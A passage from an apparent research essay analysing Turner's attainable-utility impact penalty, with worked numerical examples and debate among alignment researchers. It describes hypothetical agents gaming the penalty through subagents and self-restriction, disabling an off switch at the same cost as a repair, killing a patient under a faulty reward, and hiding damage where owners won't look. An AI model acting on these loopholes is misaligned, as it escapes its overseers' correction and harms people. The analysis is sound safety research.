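Working now has no penalty, because tomorrow's state is worth 900 whether the agent works or idles. Expanding has a penalty of $\lambda(1{,}000 - 900)/810$, or about $0.12\lambda$, and later work in the factory has no penalty. The agent prefers to stay in the workshop when $100 > 900 - 0.12\lambda$, or when $\lambda$ is above 6,480.

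This change has a drawback, which Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out to Turner. The agent can now collect any amount of reward in a single step without penalty, provided it ends the step no more able to pursue $R$ than before. That is safe only if it would be safe for an agent to pursue $R$ greedily, one step at a time. An agent that could melt down the neighbours' cars for a one-day burst of 5,000 clips would incur no penalty for doing so.

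### Dividing by the cost of doing nothing

Turner's next concern was the divisor, $Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)$, which is how well the agent can do if it idles now. This number grows as the agent becomes more powerful, so the same gain in ability brings a smaller penalty when the agent is already powerful.

He thought this was backwards. Suppose rewards are scaled so that the best conceivable outcome is 1. An agent might go from 0.5 to 0.9 just by being more useful to its designers and taking basic security precautions. To go from 0.9 to 0.99, it would probably have to take power away from people. The second gain is smaller but much more dangerous.

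A very capable agent's optimal value may also hardly ever change. Turner gives the example of a superintelligence confined to a box. It could probably talk its way out, so confinement barely reduces what it can attain under the best plan. Likewise, if the designers are going to switch the agent off in five minutes, it can prevent this now or a moment later, so the one-step comparison shows almost no difference.

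Turner and colleagues had suggested another possible divisor, the penalty for some mild action chosen by the designers. Turner now chose the amount that the agent loses by idling for one step, which is the optimal value of the present state minus the action value of doing nothing:

$$\lambda\,\frac{\big|\,\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_\varnothing)]\,\big|}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

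If idling is already the best choice, the divisor is zero, and Turner's rule is that the agent then idles.

Idling in the workshop loses $900 - 810 = 90$, so expanding has a penalty of $100\lambda/90$, or about $1.11\lambda$. Working still has no penalty. Staying in the workshop is now better than expanding when $100 > 900 - 1.11\lambda$, which means $\lambda > 720$.

The advantage is clearer with a more patient agent. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the factory is worth 10,000, the workshop 9,900, and idling for a day 9,801. With the old divisor, the penalty for expanding falls to $100\lambda/9{,}801$, about $0.01\lambda$. With the new one, it is $100\lambda/99$, about $1.01\lambda$. The gain in the numerator and the loss from idling in the divisor shrink together, so the penalty no longer fades as the steps get shorter or the agent gets more patient.

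Turner expected the fraction to be at most about 1. It is slightly higher in the workshop because the numerator uses tomorrow's values, while the denominator discounts them by a day.

The divisor has the weakest justification of all the changes. Turner said that the others follow directly from the idea of penalizing an agent for becoming more able to achieve its goal, whereas he found the divisor by looking for something that keeps making sense in many situations and is hard to manipulate. A reader thought it could be manipulated. If the best action available now is extremely good, the loss from idling is large, and dividing by it shrinks the penalty for other gains in ability. An agent might therefore arrange to have one extremely good option, then take a lesser gain while the penalty is reduced. The reader imagined it giving up the ability to colonize distant galaxies in return for total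 control of the Milky Way. Turner replied that this need not matter if reasonable plans become attractive at much stricter settings of $\lambda$ than catastrophic ones do.

### Counting only increases

The absolute value in the formula still penalizes the agent for becoming less able to achieve its goal. This made sense with auxiliary goals, because a loss of ability on some other goal might be a sign of damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which still presents AUP with a set of auxiliary goals, keeps the absolute value because it helps avoid giving the agent a reason to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. When the only goal is the agent's own, a loss means only that the agent has passed up a chance to do better, which designers often want it to do.

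Suppose the workshop stands on a site with room for one new building. The agent can build the factory that makes 100 clips a day, or a giant one that makes 1,000, and either takes a day. The workshop's optimal value is now $0.9 \times 10{,}000 = 9{,}000$, and idling for a day is worth 8,100. If the formula keeps the absolute value, the penalties are:

- giant factory: $(10{,}000 - 9{,}000)/900 = 1.11$, times $\lambda$
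- modest factory: $|1{,}000 - 9{,}000|/900 = 8.89$, times $\lambda$

The agent gets a penalty eight times as large for settling for less. Turner's last change removes this by counting only increases:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\max\!\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_\varnothing)],\; 0\big)}{V^*_R(s) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

The modest factory now has no penalty, while the giant one still has a penalty of $1.11\lambda$. The agent can also collect one-time rewards, such as shipping a crate of finished clips, without being penalized for no longer having the crate. Resisting shutdown is still penalized, because it leaves the agent more able to achieve its primary goal than if it had done nothing.

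In the original workshop, where the modest factory is the only way to expand, this last change makes no difference:

| Version of the penalty | Making 10 clips | Expanding | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R$ replaces the auxiliary goals | $0.012\lambda$ | $0.11\lambda$ | Expands below $\lambda = 810$, idles above |
| Immediate reward left out | 0 | $0.12\lambda$ | Expands below $\lambda = 6{,}480$, makes 10 clips a day above |
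| Divided by the cost of idling | 0 | $1.11\lambda$ | Expands below $\lambda = 720$, makes 10 clips a day above |
| Increases only | 0 | $1.11\lambda$ | Expands below $\lambda = 720$, makes 10 clips a day above |

Oddly, the same modest factory has a penalty of $1.11\lambda$ at the site where it is the best thing the agent could build, and no penalty at the site where a giant one is possible. The formula compares each step with the best the agent could already have done, so an agent with a much larger option can expand a good deal without penalty.

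The final formula also shows how loose the value bound can be. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, an agent in the workshop can earn 100 by making 10 clips a day, while expanding would earn it $900 - 1{,}111 = -211$, so its attainable penalized reward is 100. If somebody handed it the factory, its attainable $R$ would rise by only a ninth, from 900 to 1,000, but its attainable penalized reward, which is what it actually maximizes, would rise tenfold, from 100 to 1,000.

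Turner thought the only arbitrary choice left was what counts as doing nothing. He thought even a randomly selected action could serve as the baseline, unless that action systematically helps the agent gain ability. The workshop example supports this. If the baseline is an equal chance of idling, working and expanding, the average value of tomorrow's state is about 933 and the average action value is about 843. Expanding then has a penalty of about $67\lambda/57$, or $1.18\lambda$, close to the penalty for idling. If the baseline were always to expand, expanding would have no penalty.

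### Setting the strength of the penalty

Designers still have to choose $\lambda$. Turner and colleagues interpret it loosely as the designers' belief about how badly they may have specified the task. Few designers could put a number on that belief, so in practice Turner would start with a very high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does useful work.

This is easy in the workshop because making clips carries no penalty. The agent makes them even at $\lambda = 1{,}000{,}000$, so the designers can stop there. If they want more clips and keep lowering $\lambda$, they get the factory once it falls below 720.

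Usually, useful work will have some impact too, and Turner proved a theorem about how much larger the impact of catastrophic plans must then be. Suppose that plans earn between 0 and 1 for the task, and that doing nothing earns 0 and has no impact. A plan with task reward $r$ and impact $i$ becomes better than doing nothing once $\lambda$ falls below $r/i$. Take a reasonable plan that earns 0.3 with an impact of 1, and a catastrophic plan with an impact of 10:

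- The reasonable plan becomes worthwhile at $\lambda = 0.3/1 = 0.3$.
- The catastrophic plan earns at most 1, so it can't become worthwhile until $\lambda = 1/10 = 0.1$.

Designers who lower $\lambda$ gradually will see the reasonable plan first. They would then have to cut $\lambda$ to a third of the value at which that plan appeared before the catastrophic plan beat doing nothing.

The margin is a ratio, so the size of the steps matters. If designers halve $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.2, they get the reasonable plan. If they instead cut it to a tenth, 0.04, they skip the safe range, because the reasonable plan scores $0.3 - 0.04 = 0.26$ and the catastrophic one can score $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$. Turner adds that the starting value needs a unit, since a setting strict on one scale may be lax on another. He suggests tying the scale to something trivial, such as the impact of making one paperclip.

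The theorem is attractive because designers need only a lower limit on how much worse catastrophes score than reasonable plans, and a rough idea of how much reward the reasonable plans bring. They don't need to list every plan or know how much the faulty reward overvalues the worst ones. Turner's example of such a limit is a factor of ten. He admits that any argument for such a factor will be informal, but thinks it would at least be about the right quantity.

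His own formula may not provide the factor. If the only possible factory made 1,000 clips a day instead of 100, every value that depends on it would be ten times as large, and the penalty for building it would still be $1.11\lambda$. But building it would bring in far more reward, so $\lambda$ would have to be above 8,010 to prevent it. A single decisive step towards enormous power may therefore have the same penalty as a modest improvement elsewhere. A takeover would have a much larger penalty if it needed many steps that each raised the agent's ability, but the formula doesn't ensure that it would need them. The limit on reward also matters, because the theorem assumes that a catastrophic plan can't earn more than 1.

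*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports the general idea that a safe middle range can exist. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe when it maximizes a proxy reward (a stand-in for what people want), unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into the proxy. But if the agent's capabilities are limited tightly enough, even a proxy with a modest amount of information can lead it to improve on the present state of affairs. This result concerns direct limits on capabilities, whereas a penalty leaves existing capabilities in place and only reduces the agent's reward for extending them. A penalty therefore gives the same protection only if the agent can't avoid it.

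### Armstrong's objection

Stuart Armstrong, who had worked with Levinstein on the earlier impact measure, thought the agent could avoid the primary-goal penalty. He had already found that an agent under AUP might build a subagent, a second agent that carries on the work while the first agent's measured abilities stay the same. Turner hoped the penalty would prevent this. He reasoned that the subagent would have to stop the agent from getting any better at $R$ to keep the penalty at zero, and then the agent would have no reason to build it.

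Armstrong replied that this confuses the agent's actions with the subagent's. The formula compares what follows when *the agent* acts with what follows when it does nothing. If the subagent cripples the agent so that all the agent's actions lead to the same result, the two sides of the comparison are always equal. The penalty then disappears, and the subagent can pursue $R$ as hard as it likes.

The agent would still be penalized for building the subagent. Armstrong suggested that it could avoid this too by arranging for a delay to follow if it finishes on time but not if it finishes late. At each step, continuing and pausing then lead to the same expected reward, so the comparison again shows no gain. A reader known as Ofer raised the problem first.

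The subagent is one example of Armstrong's more general point that an agent can undermine the measure if it can place arbitrary restrictions on its own future actions, because optimal value depends on which actions the agent will have. By restricting itself at the right moment, the agent can control what the formula measures.

In the workshop example, the agent can escape the penalty completely by giving up one day of production. It expands but locks the door so that nobody can use the factory on its first day. Tomorrow's state is then worth $0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 900$, the same as if the agent had idled, so the penalty is zero. Nothing the agent does on the locked day makes any difference, so there is no penalty that day either. The day after, it has a working factory. The plan earns $0.81 \times 1{,}000 = 810$, compared with 100 for staying in the workshop, however large $\lambda$ is.

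Turner wrote that he basically agreed, and wondered whether some design would give the agent no incentive to do this. But he would be surprised if this problem were fatal, because people had often told him that some problem doomed AUP, and each time it had turned out to be a design choice he could change. Armstrong replied that people had also often announced an impact measure that worked, and each time somebody had found a way to break it. He was pleasantly surprised that he had not managed to break one half of AUP, the restriction on an agent's *lowering* its own power, though Turner's final formula leaves that half out.

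Another reader suspected that the problem is more basic than the choice of formula. The mathematics treats the agent as separate from the world it acts on, so a change the agent makes to itself may not show up as a gain in ability. Turner found this plausible. He said he would not put the final formula into a highly capable AI, and he thought it somewhat more likely than not that the problem has no clean solution, though he hadn't yet thought very hard about finding one.

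## Can an agent pursue a goal without becoming more able to achieve it?

Rohin Shah raised a problem that, unlike Armstrong's, arises even when the agent doesn't game the formula. Turner wants an agent to optimize for $R$ without becoming more able to optimize for $R$. Shah said he didn't know what that means, and that the request would have baffled him if he hadn't already read Turner's sequence.

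Optimizing for something means acting over time so that there ends up being as much of it as possible. Becoming more able to optimize for it means doing something now that lets you get more of it later than you otherwise would have. A baker who wants to sell bread tomorrow does both by mixing dough tonight. According to Shah, the two descriptions differ only for actions that pay off immediately. The closest he could get to interpreting the first without the second was therefore "be greedy", meaning take whatever reward is available now and ignore the future, which would make an agent useless if it could do nothing else.

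One can see the same point in the mathematics. The advantage of an action over idling has two parts:

$$Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,\varnothing) = \underbrace{R(s,a) - R(s,\varnothing)}_{\text{more reward now}} + \gamma\,\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_a)] - \mathbb{E}[V^*_R(s'_\varnothing)]\big)}_{\text{better placed later}}$$

Turner's final formula penalizes the second part. So if an action has a higher action value than idling, either it gives more reward now or the formula penalizes it.

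Victoria Krakovna objected that measuring ability on the task's own reward sets the task and the penalty directly against each other. She expected the agent to simply maximize $R$ if $\lambda$ is small and to do nothing if $\lambda$ is large, with no useful setting in between.

### The factory manager

Turner replied with an example in which he puts Shah in charge of a factory and asks for a lot of paperclips this month, but threatens to fire him if he increases production capacity or upgrades the machines. Shah would understand the instruction, and he wouldn't have to act greedily to follow it. He could still foresee and prevent problems, as long as the factory's capacity stayed the same.

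Turner then listed three plans:

1. Make 10 paperclips a day.
2. Make 10 paperclips a day, but also take over the planet and control a conglomerate that could make millions a day and never does.
3. Take over the planet and make millions of paperclips a day.

The first two plans produce the same number of paperclips, but the second leaves the agent able to make far more. Getting paperclips is therefore different from being able to get them, and it makes sense to ask for one without the other. The workshop has a version of each plan. Making 10 clips a day has no penalty, while building the factory has a penalty of $1.11\lambda$ whether or not the agent ever uses the extra capacity.

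Shah thought the instruction made sense only because Turner had named the forbidden acts, "increasing production capacity" and "upgrading machines", which Shah already partly understood. Even then, he was unsure whether they included repairing a broken machine, making the workers stay longer, buying another factory, using propaganda to persuade other people to give him paperclips, or switching to a different source of steel that reduces the number of defects. The steel example is awkward for Turner, who had expected an agent under the conceptual penalty to make narrow improvements in efficiency.

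Shah also asked what it would mean to optimize for curing cancer without becoming more able to cure it. A factory can run for a month on the equipment it has, but cancer research consists almost entirely of learning things that bring the researcher closer to a cure. Turner called these good questions and said he still had an intuition that the idea had some merit. He said he would either discuss the questions in a later post or think more and then explain why he agreed with Shah.

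### A day spent fetching wire

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shows how the formula treats preparation. As in the workshop, the agent gets 1 point per clip and $\gamma$ is 0.9, but now it has no wire. Fetching some takes a whole day and earns nothing. The next day, the agent can turn the wire into 10 clips, which completes the job. The discounted totals are:

- with the wire in hand: $10$
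- without it, fetching today: $0.9 \times 10 = 9$
- without it, idling today and fetching tomorrow: $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$

Fetching raises the value of tomorrow's state from 9 to 10, and idling for a day loses $9 - 8.1 = 0.9$, so the penalty for fetching is $\lambda(10-9)/0.9$, or $1.11\lambda$. Making the clips incurs no penalty because it uses up the wire. The whole plan earns $9 - 1.11\lambda$, so it stops being worthwhile when $\lambda$ rises above 8.1.

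The workshop agent incurs the same penalty of $1.11\lambda$ for building a factory that permanently multiplies its output by ten. Setting $\lambda = 1{,}000$ is strict enough to prevent that expansion, but it also stops the agent from fetching wire.

The match is no accident. Let $a$ be the best action available, and suppose it is better than idling. Write $\rho$ for the extra reward it brings now, compared with idling, and $\Delta$ for how much better placed it leaves the agent at the next step. The divisor in Turner's formula is the total advantage of the best action over idling, which is $\rho + \gamma\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is positive, the penalty is therefore

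$$\lambda\,\frac{\Delta}{\rho + \gamma\Delta}.$$

When the best action gives the same immediate reward as idling, $\rho$ is zero, $\Delta$ cancels, and the penalty is $\lambda/\gamma$, whether $\Delta$ represents a coil of wire or control of the planet. If the action gives less immediate reward than idling, $\rho$ is negative and the penalty is larger. In general, the penalty for the best action is $\lambda/\gamma$ times the share of its advantage that comes later. The formula therefore measures how long the agent has to wait for its reward, not how much power it gains along the way.

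Shah had found much the same thing in a calculation where the reward depends only on the current state, so every action available there gives the same immediate reward. Every step of the best plan then has a penalty of $\lambda/\gamma$, as long as idling would be worse. He concluded that the penalties add up to infinity, so the agent could never settle into the best plan at any value of $\lambda$. But he didn't discount the later penalties. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a penalty of $1.11\lambda$ at every step adds up to $11.1\lambda$, which a large enough reward can outweigh. His main complaint still holds, because whether a safety measure discourages the best plan should depend on whether that plan gains power, and with this penalty it doesn't.

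Shah suspected that the unusual divisor was to blame, so he also tried a constant one. He assumed a world without chance, where idling changes nothing and the agent's ability never falls. Most of the penalties along a path then cancel, and the agent in effect maximizes

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t \big[R(s_t) - k\,V^*_R(s_t)\big], \qquad k = \frac{\lambda(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}.$$

An agent like this loses points for being in good states, in proportion to how good they are. Shah thought this penalty was closer to satisficing (settling for a good enough result) or quantilizers than to measuring power, and he would rather use one of those two methods because they are simpler.

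With a constant divisor, the penalty does depend on the size of the gain. If the divisor is 1, the penalty is $\lambda$ for fetching wire and $100\lambda$ for building the factory. But the rewards, 9 and 900, also differ by a factor of a hundred, so both plans beat idling only when $\lambda$ is below 9. Turner's divisor makes matters worse, because the factory then beats idling whenever $\lambda$ is below 810, while fetching wire does so only when $\lambda$ is below 8.1.

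### When useful work and expansion begin alike

Shah's argument has a gap, though. The optimal value $V^*_R$ depends only on the best plan. An agent can collect reward over time by following a modest plan that brings it no closer to the best one, and the formula won't penalize this.

For example, let the agent fetch more wire after each batch, and add the factory, which takes a day to build and then makes 100 clips a day. Suppose first that building it requires no wire. The agent's starting position is worth 900, because it could start building today. Its position is still worth 900 once it has wire, because the best plan doesn't use the wire. So neither fetching wire nor making clips is penalized. The agent builds the factory if $\lambda$ is below about 767. Above that, it fetches wire and makes clips indefinitely, however large $\lambda$ is.

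Now suppose the factory is made of wire. The starting position is worth 810, having wire is worth 900, and the factory is worth 1,000. Fetching and building each have a penalty of $1.11\lambda$, so building the factory earns $810 - 2.11\lambda$ in total. This beats idling if $\lambda$ is below about 384. A trip for one batch of clips still earns $9 - 1.11\lambda$, which is positive only when $\lambda$ is so low that building the factory earns far more.

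| World | Low $\lambda$ | High $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| Wire only | Fetches wire and makes clips (below 8.1) | Idles |
| Factory that needs no wire | Builds the factory (below 767) | Fetches wire and makes clips |
| Factory that needs wire | Builds the factory (below 384) | Idles |

The last row matches Krakovna's prediction. No value of $\lambda$ gets the agent to make clips by the batch, and designers who lower $\lambda$ step by step go straight from an idle agent to one that builds the factory. The middle row matches what Turner hoped for and shows that Krakovna's prediction doesn't hold everywhere. It also doesn't hold in the original workshop, because clips there earn reward immediately.

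A small change would undo the result in the middle row, however. If having wire raised the value of the best plan by 2 points, from 900 to 902, fetching it would incur a penalty of $0.022\lambda$. At $\lambda = 767$ that is 17 points, more than the 9 the trip earns. The agent would then build the factory when $\lambda$ is below 810 and idle when it is above. In the real world, money, tools and knowledge are useful for both modest and enormous plans, as Turner's own theorems about power would lead one to expect, so I would guess the last row is the usual case.

 

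### Long projects

The problem gets worse as preparation gets longer. If a job takes several days of preparation before it yields its 10 clips, each of those days has a penalty of $1.11\lambda$. The job is worthwhile below $\lambda = 8.1$ with one day of preparation, below about 1.3 with five days, and below about 0.48 with ten. Shorter time steps also increase the total penalty. If the agent acts ten times a day instead of once, and the discount over a whole day stays the same, the penalties for a one-day trip add up to about $9.6\lambda$. Designers could choose a smaller $\lambda$ to compensate, but the penalty would still depend on how many steps of preparation a plan needs.

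A reader illustrated the problem to Turner with a robot arm. The agent gets a reward for each paperclip, but all it can do in the next instant is start moving its arm towards the wire. Turner pointed out that an optimal agent adds up its rewards over time, so it may take an unrewarded step to get a later reward. The agent above does this when it fetches wire, provided $\lambda$ is low enough. But Turner agreed that the formula might penalize the arm's movement heavily, and said this was one reason he wasn't satisfied with the formula.

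He had meant the agent to carry out plans with roughly the resources it already has. He compared it to a walker who starts 1,050 feet above sea level and may go anywhere between 1,000 and 1,400 feet. The walker can travel a long way without climbing much. Turner's formula doesn't set such a limit, because it compares every step with doing nothing.

Another reader imagined an agent that can earn 1 point at any time without changing anything, or complete a longer sequence of actions that earns more points, but only at the end. The longer sequence might need few resources, yet the agent could keep repeating the first action. This happens in the wire example if the agent can also bend 1 clip a day by hand from scrap. Once $\lambda$ is above about 6.4, it does so forever, though fetching wire would bring in 10 clips every two days. A penalty based on separate auxiliary goals might not discourage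 the trip, if those goals have little to do with wire. Turner said he had some sympathy with the view that using the agent's own reward isn't quite right.

Designers could instead use reward shaping, which means rewarding the preparation directly, for example by giving points for reaching the wire. This would help because the formula doesn't penalize immediate reward, but the designers would have to know which steps are useful. The reader who brought up the robot arm pointed out that nobody could reward the early stages of an ingenious new paperclip machine without recognizing what the agent was building. He expected an agent trained this way to do little more than what its designers would have thought best. Turner didn't think the comparison to imitating people was very relevant, but he accepted part of the concern.

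### A planner that is never surprised

The workshop also illustrates Shah's point that a perfect planner in a world without chance never feels impact, because it has already counted every future gain. The agent expects a total of 900 on the first morning because it plans to build the factory. After the day's building, it has earned nothing but has a factory worth 1,000, or $0.9 \times 1{,}000 = 900$ when discounted to the first morning. Its capacity has risen tenfold, but its forecast hasn't changed. In a world with chance, only good or bad luck can change the forecast, so a penalty on gains relative to expectation would fall on windfalls and miss every gain the agent planned.

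Shah saw two ways AUP's formulas get around this. One is to use auxiliary goals. The agent isn't following the best plan for those goals, so its ability to achieve them can change even if it foresees everything. The other is to compare the agent's forecast with a deliberately "dumber" one, such as what it could expect after doing nothing for one step. That makes less use of the agent's understanding of the world, and he expected the results to vary a lot between environments. A penalty on the primary goal alone relies entirely on the second method.

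Turner answered that the conceptual penalty concerns power as people intuitively see it, so an agent that acquires a great deal of money gains power even if it always expected to. He explained that this kind of power depends on the opportunities that a roughly human-level intelligence could notice and use. Shah replied that if designers may appeal to human intuition, there are plenty of other conceptual solutions, such as "be nice", "follow norms" and "do what I mean". He allowed that power may be easier than niceness to define without mentioning humans, but said that such a definition would also have to work for a perfect planner. Turner finally claimed only that the conceptual version is correct, and that its correctness is mild evidence that some formula will work.

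### More able than what?

Whether an agent has become "more able" depends on the baseline, and much of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Using the agent's own expectations fails for the reason just given. Turner's formula uses inaction, which registers the factory but registers ordinary preparation just as strongly.

The penalty applies even to repairs, which Shah asked about. Suppose a machine that makes 10 clips a day will break for good tonight unless the agent spends today repairing it. The agent's position is worth 100 after the repair and nothing if it idles. The optimal value today is 90, so the penalty for the repair is $100\lambda/90$, or about $1.11\lambda$, even though the plant ends up exactly as it was.

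Now suppose there is an off switch instead of a failing machine, and the designers will switch the agent off tonight unless it spends today disabling the switch. Every number is the same, so any value of $\lambda$ that permits the repair also permits disabling the switch. A measure based only on the agent's ability to achieve $R$ can't distinguish the two, though the designers care very much about the difference.

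One could also compare the agent with a version of itself that had idled from the start. *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives an example of what a one-step comparison misses. Once a self-driving car has accelerated towards its destination, doing nothing keeps it moving, so the agent has no incentive to brake for what lies ahead. Similarly, the formula penalizes the factory only on the day the agent builds it and afterwards treats it as part of the baseline.

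Comparing with idling from the start would penalize the factory every day, but the wire only on the day the agent fetches it. If the divisor keeps its first-day value, the factory's total penalty rises to $11.1\lambda$ while the wire's remains $1.11\lambda$. This is an improvement, but the factory still beats idling up to $\lambda = 81$, ten times the limit for the wire. The agent would also have a reason to dismantle the factory later. Vika argues that undoing one's own effects is bad when they are part of the task and good when they aren't. Giving up spare capacity seems to be one of the good cases.

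The manager in Turner's example compares the plant with how it was at the start of the month. This comparison makes sense of the instruction and allows repairs. But it doesn't work if we measure ability by optimal value, because the starting value already includes the best plan for expansion. In the workshop, a tenfold increase in output raises the optimal value by only a ninth, or about 1% for the more patient agent.

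The manager's reading therefore needs a measure of what the agent can do with its present equipment, such as clips per day, which might rise from 10 to 100. This is close to Turner's idea of opportunities that a human-level intelligence could use. Someone still has to decide whether better steel or longer hours count as new equipment. In cancer research, it is hard to say what the equipment is, because knowledge is both the means and most of the result.

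This reading also permits the agent to keep people from using its off switch, because staying on leaves its ability unchanged. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner said he often came back to the idea of comparing with the current state, but that it gives an agent strong reasons to avoid shutdown, since being switched off would be a very large change. Counting only increases would remove the penalty for being switched off but wouldn't add one for resisting.

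Turner later told the reader who brought up the robot arm that he had come to prefer penalizing an agent's average gain in ability across many goals over penalizing its gain on its own goal. He still thought there might be a good way to penalize an agent for becoming more able to pursue its own goal, but his final formula didn't provide one.

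## Which harms leave the agent's power unchanged?

Even a formula that measured gains in power perfectly would miss some harms, because an agent can do great damage without gaining any power. Krakovna gave the example of an AI in a synthetic biology lab that earns its reward by designing novel viruses. One of the viruses escapes by accident and kills most or all life on Earth. If the pandemic doesn't help the AI earn more reward, the primary-goal penalty doesn't count it, even though it penalizes the AI for reading a biology textbook, which does help.

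### Accidents

For example, suppose the AI gets 1 point per design, with $\gamma = 0.9$ as before. It produces one design a day, or two a day once it has spent a day reading. Its position is worth $0.9 \times 20 = 18$ before the reading and 20 afterwards. Idling for a day loses 1.8, so the penalty for reading is $\lambda(20-18)/1.8$, or $1.11\lambda$.

On the day the virus escapes, the penalty is zero whether or not the pandemic closes the lab. If the lab runs itself and stays open, tomorrow's state is worth 18, the same as if the AI had idled. If the lab closes, tomorrow's state is worth 0, but Turner's final formula penalizes only increases.

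Krakovna used the example to question the catastrophic convergence conjecture itself. Pandemics, accidental nuclear war and extreme climate change don't depend on anyone taking over the world, and she thought a superintelligent AI could cause one fairly easily. Another commenter imagined an agent that builds tiny self-replicating machines to make a pile of paperclips. Working out how to stop the machines would take extra time, so the agent doesn't do it, and they consume the planet. He thought that if the penalty concerned only the agent's own goal, the agent might put a barrier around its paperclip equipment and leave the rest unprotected.

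Turner and Shah answer that the penalty targets deliberate catastrophe, not every mistake. This is a fair answer for effects that nobody foresaw, because any penalty that an agent calculates from its own forecasts will miss effects the agent doesn't predict, whatever the penalty measures.

But many accidents come from known risks that somebody did too little to prevent. Suppose the AI knows that skipping a sterilization step carries a 1% chance of an escape. A measure of what people can do would count 1% of an enormous loss, but the primary-goal penalty counts nothing, so the AI skips the step if that saves any time. The AI doesn't want a pandemic, but its choice isn't quite a mistake either, since its calculation contains no error.

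The other standard answer is that an agent without extra power can't stop people from switching it off. This limits the harm from a series of small accidents, but it doesn't prevent a first accident that nobody can reverse. Turner has pointed out elsewhere that an agent may also act too fast for anyone to correct it, even if it never resists correction. He also describes an AI that does nothing except hurt one random person every day, which is harmful until people switch it off, even though they can do so at any time.

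### Losses that matter only to people

Breaking a vase harms its owner but usually doesn't reduce the robot's own power to achieve its goals. Suppose a robot gets 1 point for reaching the far side of a room. The direct route takes two steps and breaks a vase on the first, while the route around the vase takes three. The formula penalizes the robot by $1.11\lambda$ for the step that leaves it one move from its goal, because that step brings it closer, but the calculation doesn't include the vase.

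- through the vase: $0.9 - 1.11\lambda$
- round the vase: $0.9 \times (0.9 - 1.11\lambda)$

Walking around the vase amounts to starting the same plan one step later, so it is always worth nine-tenths as much as the direct route, and no value of $\lambda$ makes the robot choose it. When $\lambda$ is below 0.81, the robot crosses the room and breaks the vase, and when $\lambda$ is above 0.81, it stays where it is.

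Krakovna therefore expected the primary-goal version to do badly in SafeLife, a test game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to simple rules. An agent moves around the grid doing a task, and may wreck green patterns of living cells that the task doesn't mention. Krakovna thought the primary-goal version couldn't avoid such side effects even in principle. The older version of AUP, which uses auxiliary goals, preserves options in environments of this kind, as Turner reports in his thesis.

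Turner agreed that it would perform poorly, but said the conjecture isn't relevant to SafeLife because the game has no other agents for the player to gain power over. He suggested treating the player as the only interface through which people can act on a level. The agent should then protect people's abilities by protecting its own ability to achieve many goals. He called it a great question where the boundary lies between worlds like this and worlds where power over others is the main concern.

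Krakovna was not reassured. If she cares only about the green patterns and nobody can replace them, then an agent that destroys them has destroyed her ability to get what she wants. This meets Turner's own definition of a catastrophe for her, although the agent has gained no power. The boundary is hard to draw outside games too. A household robot isn't the only way to move a vase, since the owner can move it by hand, but a robot that tends a remote greenhouse may be the only way to save the plants.

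Turner's other reply is that an agent that is capable enough may realize that breaking vases would get it into trouble, and it will then avoid breaking them for as long as people have power over it. He also thought that if researchers can't deal with power-seeking, they certainly can't deal with both power-seeking and small side effects, so he set out to solve power-seeking.

This may need very little supervision to work. Say the robot expects to earn 1 point a day indefinitely, and breaking the vase saves it time worth 0.1 points today. If the owner finds out, the robot goes to the scrapyard and loses 9 points. It walks round the vase if the chance of discovery is above about 1.1%.

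The same calculation shows that the reply fails when the robot is on its last job, because it has no future work to lose, or alone in the house, because it is much less likely to be found out. The formula penalizes hiding the pieces afterwards, because that leaves the robot better placed than if it had done nothing and waited for the owner to find them. But this penalty is $1.11\lambda$, the same as for repairing a machine, and breaking things where nobody will look has no penalty. The reply also depends on the owner minding the damage and connecting it with the robot.

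### Power the agent already has

One commenter described an AI assistant whose job is to keep a patient healthy. Its designers measure success badly, so the assistant gets the best score if the patient is dead and can't fall ill. Killing the patient doesn't make the assistant more powerful, and would probably lead people to switch it off.

Suppose the assistant gets 1 point for each day on which the patient isn't ill, and the patient is normally ill one day in ten. Over ten days, leaving the patient alone earns 9 points and killing the patient earns 10, because a dead patient is never ill. The assistant's attainable utility was already 10 before it acted, because it could have killed the patient that day. Killing the patient doesn't raise that utility, so the penalty is zero at every value of $\lambda$.

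Optimal value already accounts for everything the agent could do, so using an existing ability does not itself count as a gain in ability. Another reader noted that an agent can cause great harm with the resources it already has, without acquiring more.

Turner asked why an agent would be motivated to kill anyone, since killing usually benefits an agent only when it leads to more power. When the commenter gave the example of the health assistant, Turner replied that a single death isn't a catastrophe in his sense, though he accepted that the agent might still do bad things. The threat of being switched off can also deter the assistant. If the patient's family would switch it off the next day, killing the patient earns it only 1 point, so it leaves the patient alone.

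Neither reply depends on the penalty, and both get weaker as the agent's job gets bigger. If the assistant looks after the health of a whole country and uses the same faulty score, the penalty for killing everyone is still zero, but the result is now a catastrophe by any definition, and there may be nobody left to switch the assistant off. The designers' best protection in that case is to avoid giving the agent that much power.

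### Harm that pays at once

Hubinger pointed out that leaving out immediate reward also exempts quick harms, such as melting down the neighbours' cars to make more paperclips for one day.

How much harm escapes the penalty this way depends on the length of a time step, which the designers choose for other reasons. If the day is split into two steps, the agent gathers the cars in the morning and melts them in the afternoon. Gathering them earns nothing but brings the agent closer to a large reward, so it now has a penalty of about $1.05\lambda$, even though the harm to the neighbours is the same. A shorter step makes the formula penalize more quick harms, but also more of the ordinary preparation that the agent's work requires.

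Designers could put immediate reward back into the penalty. The agent would then be penalized for making clips from stolen cars, but also for making them from legitimately obtained steel. Both affect the agent's ability to achieve $R$ in the same way, since a clip is worth 1 point wherever the steel came from.

The neighbours still have their power after the burst, so they can have the agent switched off before it does more harm. That makes it easier to stop than an agent that has taken control. This helps less if the one step is something like emptying a pension fund, because the money may be gone before anyone looks.

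### Slow harms

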